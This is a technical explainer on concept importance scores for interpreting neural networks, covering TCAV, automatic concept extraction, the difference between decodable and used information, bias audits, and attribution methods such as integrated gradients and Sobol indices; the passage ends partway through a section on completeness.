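# Concept importance scores in neural network interpretability: how they are defined, used and checked for reliability

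## What a concept importance score is and why analysts need one

A concept importance score is a number meant to express how much a concept matters to a neural network's output. A concept is a human-readable property, such as stripes, a colour, a steering wheel or a patient's sex. Analysts can use these scores to say that stripes matter more than dots when a particular network classifies photographs as zebras, both for a single photograph and for the whole class. Most research on these scores concerns image classifiers, but some now concerns language models.

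Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, colour each pixel of a single picture by its weight in the output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could tell from these maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on photographs with a caption printed in the image, and used accuracy on caption-free photographs to work out how far each network depended on the picture. They then showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 online workers, who correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Saliency maps can also highlight an object, such as a cab, without showing whether its colour, shape or lettering mattered. Concept importance scores are meant to measure how much each of those concepts mattered.

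### Cutting the network in two

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as "zebra" or "cab". The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and a final calculation converts the logits into probabilities. A stack of layers computes the logits from the pixel values, with each layer turning one list of numbers into another.

To study concepts, analysts split the network in two at one layer. The first part, h, turns an input x into that layer's activations, which are a list of numbers. The second part, g, turns the activations into logits, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). Analysts most often split the network just before the last layer. In the chest X-ray networks that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, h turns a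 scan into 1,024 numbers, and g only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

None of those 1,024 numbers has a predefined meaning, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per activation. A direction in that space specifies how much to change each activation relative to the others, for example raising one a little, lowering another by twice as much and leaving a third alone. A direction represents stripes if striped images lie further along it than other images do.

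The gradient of a logit is also a list with one entry per activation. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit would rise if that activation rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Combining the gradient with the stripes direction gives the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations move towards stripes. Many importance scores start from this rate. Others use ablation, a coarser method that deletes the concept from the activations and runs g again.

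### Where the concepts come from

An analyst can define a concept with example pictures. Kim and colleagues collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures, run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. With only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, they found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The analyst can also test concepts that were not among the network's training labels.

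The drawback is that somebody has to think of the concept first. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that an analyst may test several mildly relevant concepts and never think of the one that most influences the network's predictions. Labelling examples also costs money.

The alternative is to extract concepts automatically. The analyst runs n images through h, usually images of one class, and stacks their activations into a table A with n rows and one column per activation. An algorithm then searches for k directions, the columns of a matrix V, and for a matrix of coefficients U, such that

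A ≈ UVᵀ.

A weighted sum of the same k directions approximates each image's activations. These directions form the concept dictionary V, and each row of U records how much of each concept one image contains. For example, suppose a layer has three activations and the dictionary has two concepts, "grass" = (0, 4, 1) and "fur" = (1, 0.5, 0). An image with activations (2, 5, 1) is then one part grass and two parts fur.

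*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several separately developed extraction methods all minimize the squared difference between A and UVᵀ. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

| Method | Restriction | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each image gets exactly one concept, with coefficient 1 | An image cannot be part grass and part fur |
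| Principal components | The directions are at right angles to one another | Closest reconstruction, but a concept present in every image of the class can go missing, because it does not vary |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative numbers in U or V | Concepts can only add up, so they tend to look like parts of things |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, with only a few non-zero coefficients per image | Few concepts are active on any one image, even when the dictionary is large |

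On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for principal components, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. Although principal components gave the lowest error, they preferred non-negative factorisation, partly because people find its concepts easier to read. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also uses non-negative factorisation to extract concepts, then scores them by how much they change the network's output for one class relative to a specified rival.

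Because the reconstruction is only approximate, scores computed from a dictionary explain the output that g gives for the reconstructed activations, which may differ from its output for the real ones. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) shows that the typical difference is at most the reconstruction error multiplied by the steepness of g, meaning the most that g can magnify a change in its input. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations well can therefore still produce inaccurate logits if g is steep.

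### Decodable is not the same as used

The algorithm that finds A ≈ UVᵀ chooses directions that reconstruct the activations, without considering how g computes the logits from them. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards, which may be a large part of what the activations encode but have no effect on the classification. In the toy layer above, suppose the St Bernard logit is simply the first activation. Grass accounts for most of the list (2, 5, 1) but contributes nothing to the first activation, so deleting it doesn't change the logit.

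A concept that an analyst supplies can also be present in a network's activations without affecting its output. If a linear classifier can use the activations to separate striped pictures from random ones, stripes are decodable. Reliance is a stronger condition. The network relies on stripes only if changing them would change its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

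In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, but colour was unrelated to orientation, so the network didn't need it for the task. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images, and its activations still encoded colour well enough to yield a statistically significant concept activation vector (CAV).

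The same confusion has consequences in medicine. Earlier work found that a patient's race can be predicted from the activations of networks trained to detect disease, and warned that such networks might base diagnoses on it. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test with more backbones (their word for the first part of the network). They froze each backbone and trained a new last layer to predict race. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

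The AUC was 0.78 to 0.80 for the disease network, depending on the racial group, 0.77 to 0.79 for a backbone trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for a backbone with random weights. A network that was never trained on X-rays cannot have learned race as a diagnostic cue, so the test cannot be used to tell whether the disease network did. Glocker and colleagues conclude that decodability is necessary for use but not sufficient. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) gives the same warning about newer networks that pair scans with text.

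Interventions can partly show whether a network uses the information that can be decoded from it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, the architecture behind language models, to predict closing brackets in nested strings. The number of open brackets, or depth, was decodable, with a correlation of about 0.67 between decoded and true depth on the harder versions of the task. But ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. These networks have only two layers, and the task depends on finding one earlier symbol, which may widen the gap between what is decodable and what is used. Further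 interventions also suggested that the decodable directions help set up the attention link, so it is safer to call them "not needed" than "not used".

How much a network relies on a concept also depends on the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that several indicators of data quality can be reliably decoded from a physics network, but that neither removing nor imposing them changed the network's estimate of a particle's direction. A concept's importance score is therefore always specific to a particular output.

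Fel and colleagues found that every automatic method they reviewed first extracts concepts and then scores their importance. Extraction yields so many concepts that the dictionaries, pooled over all classes, typically contain more directions than the layer has activations. Scoring varies the concepts' coefficients, feeds the reconstructed activations to g, the rest of the network, and records how the output changes.

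### One photograph or a whole class

A score can measure a concept's importance for a single input. For example, a doctor may want to know why the network diagnosed a particular patient, and the answer may have little to do with patients in general. The doctor can't get this answer from the concept coefficients alone because, according to *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the size of a concept's value on an image is not its importance for that image. In the toy layer, for example, grass had a coefficient of 1 but an importance of zero.

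Class-level scores summarise many inputs, often as a plain average. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) suggests averaging the score of "striped" over about 200 photographs to get its importance for "zebra". Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, also average over the class but keep the individual scores. They object to methods that score only classes, because these treat a steering wheel as equally important for every car photograph, even those that do not show one.

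Averaging can also hide a concept that matters a great deal in a few cases. Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs as "car", each time with a logit 4 points above the runner-up's. Window glass adds 1 point to the car logit in every photograph, so its average is 1. A steering wheel adds 10 points in five interior shots and nothing in the others, so its average is 0.5. Glass therefore ranks higher for the class, even though deleting it would change no classifications and deleting the steering wheel would change five. Averaging also hides a concept that raises the logit in half the photographs and lowers it equally in the rest, because its average is zero.

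Fel and colleagues partly address this by splitting class-level importance in two. They score every concept on every image and note which ranks highest. A concept's prevalence depends on how often it ranks highest, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on the images where it does. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked highest in 90% of images. "Pile of round, yellow objects" ranked highest much less often, and the network was right on only 40% of the images where it did. A single average would have hidden that weakness. Prevalence can still mislead, though, since a concept that always ranks a close second has a prevalence of zero.

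Concept importance scores for a single input matter most when the network is wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that the concepts that are important for a class may not be the ones that led the network to misclassify an individual image. Fel and colleagues examined two images misclassified as "lemon". They traced the error on an orange to the peel texture the two fruits share, and the error on a cathedral roof to the roof's wedge shape.

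### What analysts use the scores for

Much of the demand for these scores comes from audits for bias and for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the available data but will fail or do harm elsewhere. Kim and colleagues scored two widely used photograph classifiers that had no labels for gender or race. They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and they quantified an earlier observation linking ping-pong balls to a particular race.

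Medical audits are harder, because age and sex can have real links to disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, took six networks that turn eye photographs or chest X-rays into activations, removed the directions for age and sex, and retrained simple disease classifiers on what was left. Performance fell in all 12 combinations of network and diagnostic task, by as much as 0.09 AUC for glaucoma. Such a fall is ambiguous. The classifier may have been treating old eyes as diseased, or glaucoma and ageing may alter the same part of the eye, in which case removing age also removes real evidence of disease.

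Sharma therefore repeated the test on pairs of ill and healthy patients of similar age and, where there were enough pairs, the same sex. Any remaining drop in AUC was no larger than 0.005, the smallest difference the test could detect, which points to a shortcut. Because the classifiers were new, the result is about what a classifier will learn from these activations, and a hospital would still have to test the one it has installed.

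Scores also help diagnose errors. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and too often graded mild cases as moderate. A type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease had a high score for the mild grade, which is consistent with the error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

Importance scores can also help engineers choose which concepts to edit. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* lists steering and unlearning among the current uses of extracted concepts. Steering means pushing activations along a concept's direction to change the output, and unlearning means removing something the network has learned. Editing a concept that can be decoded but that the network doesn't use won't change the output, as with the quality indicators in the neutrino network.

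These jobs call for different scores, because "importance" can mean four things. Sensitivity measures whether the logit would rise if the activations moved a tiny step towards the concept. Contribution measures how much of the network's actual output comes from the concept. Causal effect measures how the output would change if someone changed the concept in the input itself, for instance by painting out a zebra's stripes. Importance given other concepts measures how much the concept adds after the analyst accounts for the others.

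## Importance as sensitivity to a small step towards a concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is the best-known method for scoring a concept's importance. Kim and colleagues designed it to measure how sensitive a network's output is to a tiny step towards the concept. It works on a trained network without retraining, and many later methods follow the same procedure with one or two changes.

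### Finding the direction

To score stripes for the class "zebra", an analyst collects striped pictures and random ones, and chooses the layer at which to split the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks that read tissue slides, warns that TCAV's reliability depends heavily on the quality, number and variety of the example pictures. The best layer depends on the concept. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), networks pick up colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts, such as a sticking plaster, closer to the output.

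The analyst then trains the linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and labels the picture "striped" if the total passes a threshold. The boundary between the two labels is flat, and the weights form a vector perpendicular to it that points towards the striped side. The CAV, v, is this vector scaled to a length of 1. Kim and colleagues also test the classifier on pictures not used in training. If it can't distinguish striped pictures from random ones, the CAV gives no information about stripes.

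*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original code uses a linear support vector machine as its default classifier and that logistic regression is also common. Some analysts skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the negative pictures from those of the concept pictures. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept-based saliency maps, does this because the result is more robust to perturbations. Subtraction is also about 46 times faster on average, according to a figure that Wenkmann and Garreau cite.

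All of these versions assume that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, show how this can fail, using a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, so the network can still classify them, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the other two. They instead draw a curved region around the striped examples and report the fraction of a class that falls inside it. This calculation doesn't use g, the part of the network that computes the logits, so it measures how often the concept is present in a class's activations, not whether the logit depends on it.

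### From a direction to a score

For each input x in the class, the analyst computes the rate at which the logit starts to rise along the CAV, called the directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v.

Here ∇g is the gradient of the zebra logit, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which S is positive.

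For example, take a layer with two activations, a CAV of v = (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | Yes |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | No |
| 4 | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 + 0 = 0.06 | Yes |
| 5 | (3, 2) | 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4 | Yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. The fourth photograph counts as much as the fifth, although its sensitivity is more than 50 times smaller. If every gradient shrank a hundredfold, the average sensitivity would fall from about 1 to about 0.01, but the score would still be 0.8. The score measures how consistent a concept's influence is across the class, not how large it is.

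Schrouff and colleagues explain that the score ignores the size of each derivative and uses only its sign because nobody knows in advance what counts as large in a given network. But this means, as *Visual-TCAV* points out, that "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction. *α-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a family of alternative scores, calls this all-or-nothing counting overconfident.

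An experiment on skin cancer classifiers came close to the hundredfold shrinkage. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained one network on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn. Its logits had a standard deviation of 0.12 across images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real melanoma classifiers. Yet its largest TCAV effect (the gap between a concept's score and the score for random pictures) was 83% of the typical figure for the real ones.

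The score is even less informative when g is linear. The gradient is then the same for every input, so S has the same sign for the whole class and the score can only be 0 or 1. This is common because many image classifiers apply only an average and a weighted sum after the last layer. Every TCAV run by Rahman and colleagues at such a layer gave exactly 0 or 1. The chest X-ray networks also end in a weighted sum, so they would behave the same way.

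Near-linearity also makes it hard to compare layers. Kim and colleagues treat scores from layers near the logits as evidence of more direct influence, and they found that the signal for race in the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) also saw a closely related score become more extreme towards the output. They attribute this to the rest of the network becoming closer to linear as less of it remains. A score that rises with depth may therefore reflect the shape of g rather than a growing reliance on the concept.

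Two programs can also give S opposite signs. According to the documentation for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, a function in the PyTorch Concepts library, the original TCAV code differentiates the training loss, although the original paper defines S with the logit. The loss depends on the probability of the class, and therefore on the logits of the other classes too. Suppose a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 3, and all other classes have negligible probability. The step counts as positive under the paper's definition, but the probability of "zebra" falls, so it counts as negative in the code.

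### Testing a score against chance

Any two sets of pictures will produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent effect. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter when there are several tests and in their case halved it. Using this procedure, they rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer.

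A weakness of this design is that all 500 CAVs come from the same concept pictures, so they tend to point in similar directions and give similar scores. An arbitrary set of pictures could do the same if the analyst reused it in every run. Agreement between the runs is therefore weak evidence that the concept is relevant to the network.

It is better to compare a concept's score with the scores of random directions. Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the published TCAV code already makes this comparison, although the TCAV paper describes a test against 0.5. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) makes it with 20 sets of negative pictures per concept and paired t-tests. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) builds the comparison into the score by counting the inputs for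 which the output is more sensitive to the concept than to a random one, and repeats the procedure 25 times.

Pfau and colleagues checked how often TCAV gives a significant result where there should be no effect. They tested concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, texture for "great white shark" and colour for "apron", and the results were significant in every layer they tested. They attributed this partly to the t-test, which underestimates how widely the scores of random directions vary. They replaced it with a permutation test, which trains 500 CAVs, each on a new shuffle of the concept labels among the pictures, and records their scores. The p-value is the fraction of these scores at least as extreme as the score from the real labels.

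For texture and sharks, before any correction for multiple tests, the permutation test cut TCAV's false positive rate from 100% to 60%. With Pfau and colleagues' own sensitivity measure in place of TCAV's, the rate fell from 93% to 13%. Nobody knows whether the network ignores texture in shark photographs, so some of the results counted as false positives may be true positives.

Even when the test is sound, its p-value doesn't measure importance, because it also depends on the number of runs. The t-test divides the gap between the average score and 0.5 by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The p-value is about 0.4 after 20 runs and about 0.00001 after 500, although neither the network nor the concept has changed. A second concept that averages 0.9 over 10 runs, with a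 standard deviation of 0.2, has a p-value of about 0.0001. Ranking the two concepts by p-value would put the first one, after 500 runs, above the second. *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017), guidance from the American Statistical Association, states that a smaller p-value doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect.

This matters for Schrouff and colleagues' network, which didn't need colour to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Its sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the TCAV score for colour was still significant in two of the three layers.

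### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Pictures of brown hair and black hair, for example, both differ from random pictures by showing hair. Kim and colleagues therefore also train relative CAVs, using pictures of related concepts as the negative examples. A relative CAV for stripes might separate striped textures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. Many of their best-known results, including the link between "female" and "apron", use relative CAVs.

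A relative score measures something narrower than an ordinary score, because a step along a relative CAV adds one concept and removes the other. Suppose a step from random pictures towards stripes would lower a class's logit by 1, and a step towards dots would lower it by 3. A step from dots to stripes would then raise the logit by 2, so stripes would get a high relative score for the class even though adding them to random pictures lowers its logit.

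Analysts can also balance the rival concept across the positive and negative sets. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* does this for polyps and surgical instruments, which often appear in the same picture. Each set had 45 images, and for the polyp CAV, 20 images in each set showed instruments. The presence of instruments then doesn't help the classifier separate the two sets, so the CAV should point towards polyps alone.

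### Early evidence from captions and eye scans

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues used four networks trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The chance that a random word replaced the correct caption differed for each network. The researchers computed one CAV from the pictures and another from captions surrounded by scrambled pixels, then compared the TCAV scores with each network's accuracy on photographs without captions.

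The scores followed the accuracy closely. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks on both measures. For cucumbers, their relative importance varied, and the picture's score rose with the accuracy as the captions became less reliable. This was encouraging, but the test covered only two concepts and four networks. Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect standard for judging the scores, because a network that can recognise a cab without a caption may still use the caption when there is one.

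The online workers who did little better than chance with saliency maps saw maps from two of these networks, the ones with 0% and 100% random captions. They rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales and said how confident they were. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better with them.

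Schrouff and colleagues later tested whether concept scores help people by asking 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label a picture "zebra". People with no explanation were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw concept scores for the whole class. Accuracy rose to 82% only when participants also saw scores for each picture. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that guessing the outcome for single pictures, many of them borderline cases, may not be a fair test of class-level scores.

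Rahman and colleagues have since run a larger test with known answers. They trained 16 networks, each to detect one feature of skin lesions, such as irregular pigmentation, and checked whether TCAV ranked that feature first. It did for 11 of them. The five failures included all four networks built on a vision transformer, a newer design than the one Kim and colleagues used. Rahman and colleagues limit their conclusion to the layers and versions of TCAV they tried.

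Kim and colleagues ran a less controlled test on the network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the most severe grade, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For the mild grade, tiny aneurysms typical of mild disease scored high. So did other aneurysms, which Kim and colleagues connect to the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

A high score for the mild grade is not enough to explain the error. It means that a step towards those aneurysms would usually raise the mild logit, which on its own would make a moderate grade less likely. To explain the error, the same step would have to raise the moderate logit by more, which the score for the mild grade doesn't measure. Analysts could check this by computing the sensitivity of the moderate logit on the mild scans.

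### Auditing a speaking test

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) applies the same idea to two automatic graders of English speaking tests, which can affect people's immigration status and jobs. One grader uses the language model BERT to process a transcript of the candidate's answers. The other uses the speech model Whisper to process the recording as well as the transcript. Labroo and colleagues trained CAVs for gender, age, first language and proficiency, using recordings of 1,657 speakers.

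These graders output a mark rather than a class, so Labroo and colleagues changed the score. For each speaker, they took the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the mark, subtracted it from 1, and averaged the results. A value of 1 means the concept's direction is at right angles to the gradient, so a small step along it leaves the mark unchanged. A value below 1 means a step towards the concept raises the mark, and a value above 1 means the step lowers it. The table also gives the accuracy of the classifier used to find each CAV, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

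| Concept | BERT, 20-number layer | Whisper, 2,048-number layer | Whisper, 64-number layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Accuracy 52%, score 1.11 | Accuracy 85%, score 1.02 | Accuracy 62%, score 1.04 |
| First language Dutch | Accuracy 66%, score 0.52 | Accuracy 89%, score 0.96 | Accuracy 71%, score 0.89 |
| Elementary level (A2) or above | Accuracy 87%, score 0.46 | Accuracy 92%, score 0.83 | Accuracy 89%, score 0.89 |

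Gender is much easier to decode from the Whisper grader's larger layer than from BERT's, but the Whisper grader's mark is almost insensitive to gender, so Labroo and colleagues don't treat the easier decoding as a sign of bias.

The Dutch result is harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 6, human examiners gave Dutch speakers an average of 0.82 points more than other candidates. The BERT grader may favour Dutch speakers unfairly, or the CAV for "Dutch" may partly represent good English.

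The scores are also hard to compare between layers. Like TCAV, the cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so a score of 0.52 doesn't measure how many points the grader adds for sounding Dutch. The cosine's typical size also depends on the number of activations. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.22 for 20 activations and 0.02 for 2,048. BERT's score of 1.11 for gender is therefore well within the range of a random direction, and the classifier behind it was barely better than guessing.

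Comparing concepts within one layer is safer. In the Whisper grader's larger layer, being Dutch had much less influence by this measure than reaching elementary level. The two scores were equal in the smaller layer, which is closer to the output mark, so the audit doesn't show that the grader is free of first-language bias.

Labroo and colleagues also learned the CAVs from a sparse autoencoder's representation of the activations. This made the concepts easier to decode, but the measured sensitivity mostly shrank. BERT's score for Dutch rose from 0.52 to 0.92, which would have hidden the clearest warning sign in the audit.

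### What a derivative cannot show

A derivative describes the effect of an extremely small step from the current activations. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high derivative could accompany a rise in predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Pfau and colleagues therefore take a step of fixed size along the CAV, run g again and record the change in the output.

They compared the fixed step with the derivative on tissue slides, using a network trained on data in which cancerous tissue had extra contrast. They changed the contrast of each slide by 3%, recorded how far the output moved, and checked whether each method correctly ranked pairs of slides by sensitivity. In an early layer, the fixed step ranked 92% of pairs correctly and the derivative 45%, which is no better than guessing. In three later layers, the fixed step was right for 83% to 91% of pairs and the derivative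 for 68% to 70%.

The derivative can also be zero when a concept matters a lot. Suppose the zebra logit rises as a picture becomes more striped and then levels off. Adding a stripe to a heavily striped zebra would then make no difference, but removing all its stripes would reverse the whole rise. TCAV counts only sensitivities above zero, so if the logit has levelled off in every photograph, the concept gets a score of 0, the same as one that always lowers the logit. Slight differences between CAVs can also flip the signs of sensitivities close to zero, which is one reason scores vary from run to run.

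Conversely, the derivative can be positive when the concept is absent. If the car logit is a weighted sum of concepts that includes steering wheels, its sensitivity to steering wheels is the same for a photograph of a dashboard as for one of a closed bonnet. To work out how much the steering wheel concept added to the logit for a particular photograph, the analyst also needs to know how much of the concept the photograph contains.

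## Importance as a share of the output

An importance score can multiply the output's sensitivity to a concept by the amount of that concept in the photograph. A photograph of a closed bonnet then gets a steering-wheel score of zero, because no steering wheel is visible. These scores divide the output for one photograph among the concepts in it. For example, stripes might contribute 2 of the 4.1 points in a photograph's zebra score.

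To calculate them, the analyst feeds a photograph's reconstructed activations uVᵀ to g. The logit then depends on the concept coefficients in u, which the analyst can change one at a time or all together.

A toy network shows how the scores work and why they disagree. Suppose the dictionary has four concepts and the zebra logit is

logit = 4·min(1, stripes + mane) + 0.1·sky + 0·grass.

The "min" caps the sum of stripes and mane at 1. In the photograph to be explained, all four coefficients are 1, so the logit is 4.1. Either stripes or mane alone would add 4 to the logit, and both together add no more than that. Sky adds 0.1 and grass adds nothing.

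### Removing, adding and accumulating

In their *Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues adapted several methods for scoring pixels so that they score concepts instead. The simplest is gradient times input:

φᵢ = uᵢ · ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ.

The score for concept i is its amount multiplied by the rate at which the logit rises with it. In the toy network, stripes and mane add up to 2, well past the cap, so a small change in either doesn't affect the logit and both score 0. Sky scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

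Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the logit falls:

φᵢ = g(uVᵀ) − g(u₋ᵢVᵀ),

where u₋ᵢ is u with the coefficient of concept i set to zero. If the analyst removes the stripes, the mane still earns all 4 points, and the reverse is also true. The scores are again 0 for stripes, 0 for mane and 0.1 for sky. By both methods, sky is the most important concept in a photograph of a zebra.

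The analyst could instead start with nothing and add a single concept. Stripes and mane then score 4 each and sky scores 0.1. These scores add up to 8.1, almost twice the actual logit.

Integrated gradients gives an answer between these extremes. It starts from a baseline u′, usually with every coefficient at zero, moves in a straight line to u, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

φᵢ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(wVᵀ)/∂wᵢ dα, where w = u′ + α(u − u′).

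As α goes from 0 to 1, w moves from the baseline to the real photograph. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which applies the method to pixels, explains that the gradient at a single point may be uninformative because the output has levelled off there. In the toy network, all four coefficients grow together. Over the first half of the path, stripes and mane add up to less than 1 and each has a gradient of 4. Over the second half, both gradients are 0. Each therefore has an average gradient of 2 and gets a score of 2. Sky gets 0.1 and grass gets 0.

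In practice, a computer averages the gradient at a limited number of points on the path. Fel and colleagues used 30, and *OPTIMUS-Prime* recommends 50 to 300.

The scores from integrated gradients add up to 4.1, the whole logit. A requirement known as efficiency is that the scores must add up to the difference between the output at the baseline and the output for the real input. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains that the method follows a path from the baseline to satisfy requirements such as this one.

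Shares can also be negative if a concept lowers the logit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* uses integrated gradients partly for this reason. To summarise many images, it reports both the average share and the average absolute share. Comparing the two averages reveals concepts whose positive and negative shares cancel out.

The choice between these formulas matters only when g is nonlinear. If g is a weighted sum and the baseline is zero, gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all equal the concept's coefficient multiplied by its weight.

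### CRAFT and the Sobol index

CRAFT extracts concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation and ranks them by their total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how changes in a model's inputs affect its output. The method varies the concepts at random and measures how much the output fluctuates. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) argue that directional derivatives like TCAV's are too noisy, and that the noise grows with the layer's distance from the output.

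They multiply each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask. The masks M are independent of one another, and every value is equally likely. The total Sobol index of concept i is

STᵢ = E[Var(g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ) | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ)),

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and M₋ᵢ stands for all the masks except the one for concept i. In words, the analyst fixes every other mask, lets mask i vary and measures the variance of the logit. The analyst then averages this variance over many settings of the other masks and divides it by the variance when all the masks vary.

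In the toy network, the indices are about 0.60 for stripes, 0.60 for mane, 0.001 for sky and 0 for grass. The indices for stripes and mane each include 0.40 from the concept's own effect and 0.20 from the interaction between the two. Because the interaction is counted twice, the four indices add up to about 1.2, so they are not strictly shares, although analysts use them for the same purpose.

Variance also exaggerates the differences between concepts, because it depends on the square of an effect. Integrated gradients give stripes 20 times as much importance as sky, but the Sobol index gives them about 640 times as much. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that always lowers the logit by 3 points gets the same index as one that always raises it by 3. This is why *Contrastive Concept Importance* rejects Sobol indices. *FACE* (2025), a more recent method for extracting concepts, still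 uses them.

Fel, Picard and colleagues illustrate CRAFT with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow.

They also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's answers. In a task with huskies and wolves, people who saw only the class-level concepts were right about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for people with no explanation. People who saw concepts from ACE, an older method that ranks them by TCAV score, were right 71% of the time. The two methods also extract concepts differently, so the improvement over ACE may not come from the Sobol indices. In a harder task with two species of fox, people did no better with either method than with no explanation.

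### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

A share of the output is hard to interpret if the dictionary misses much of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring how much a set of concepts can explain before dividing the credit among its members. They call this the set's completeness:

η = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

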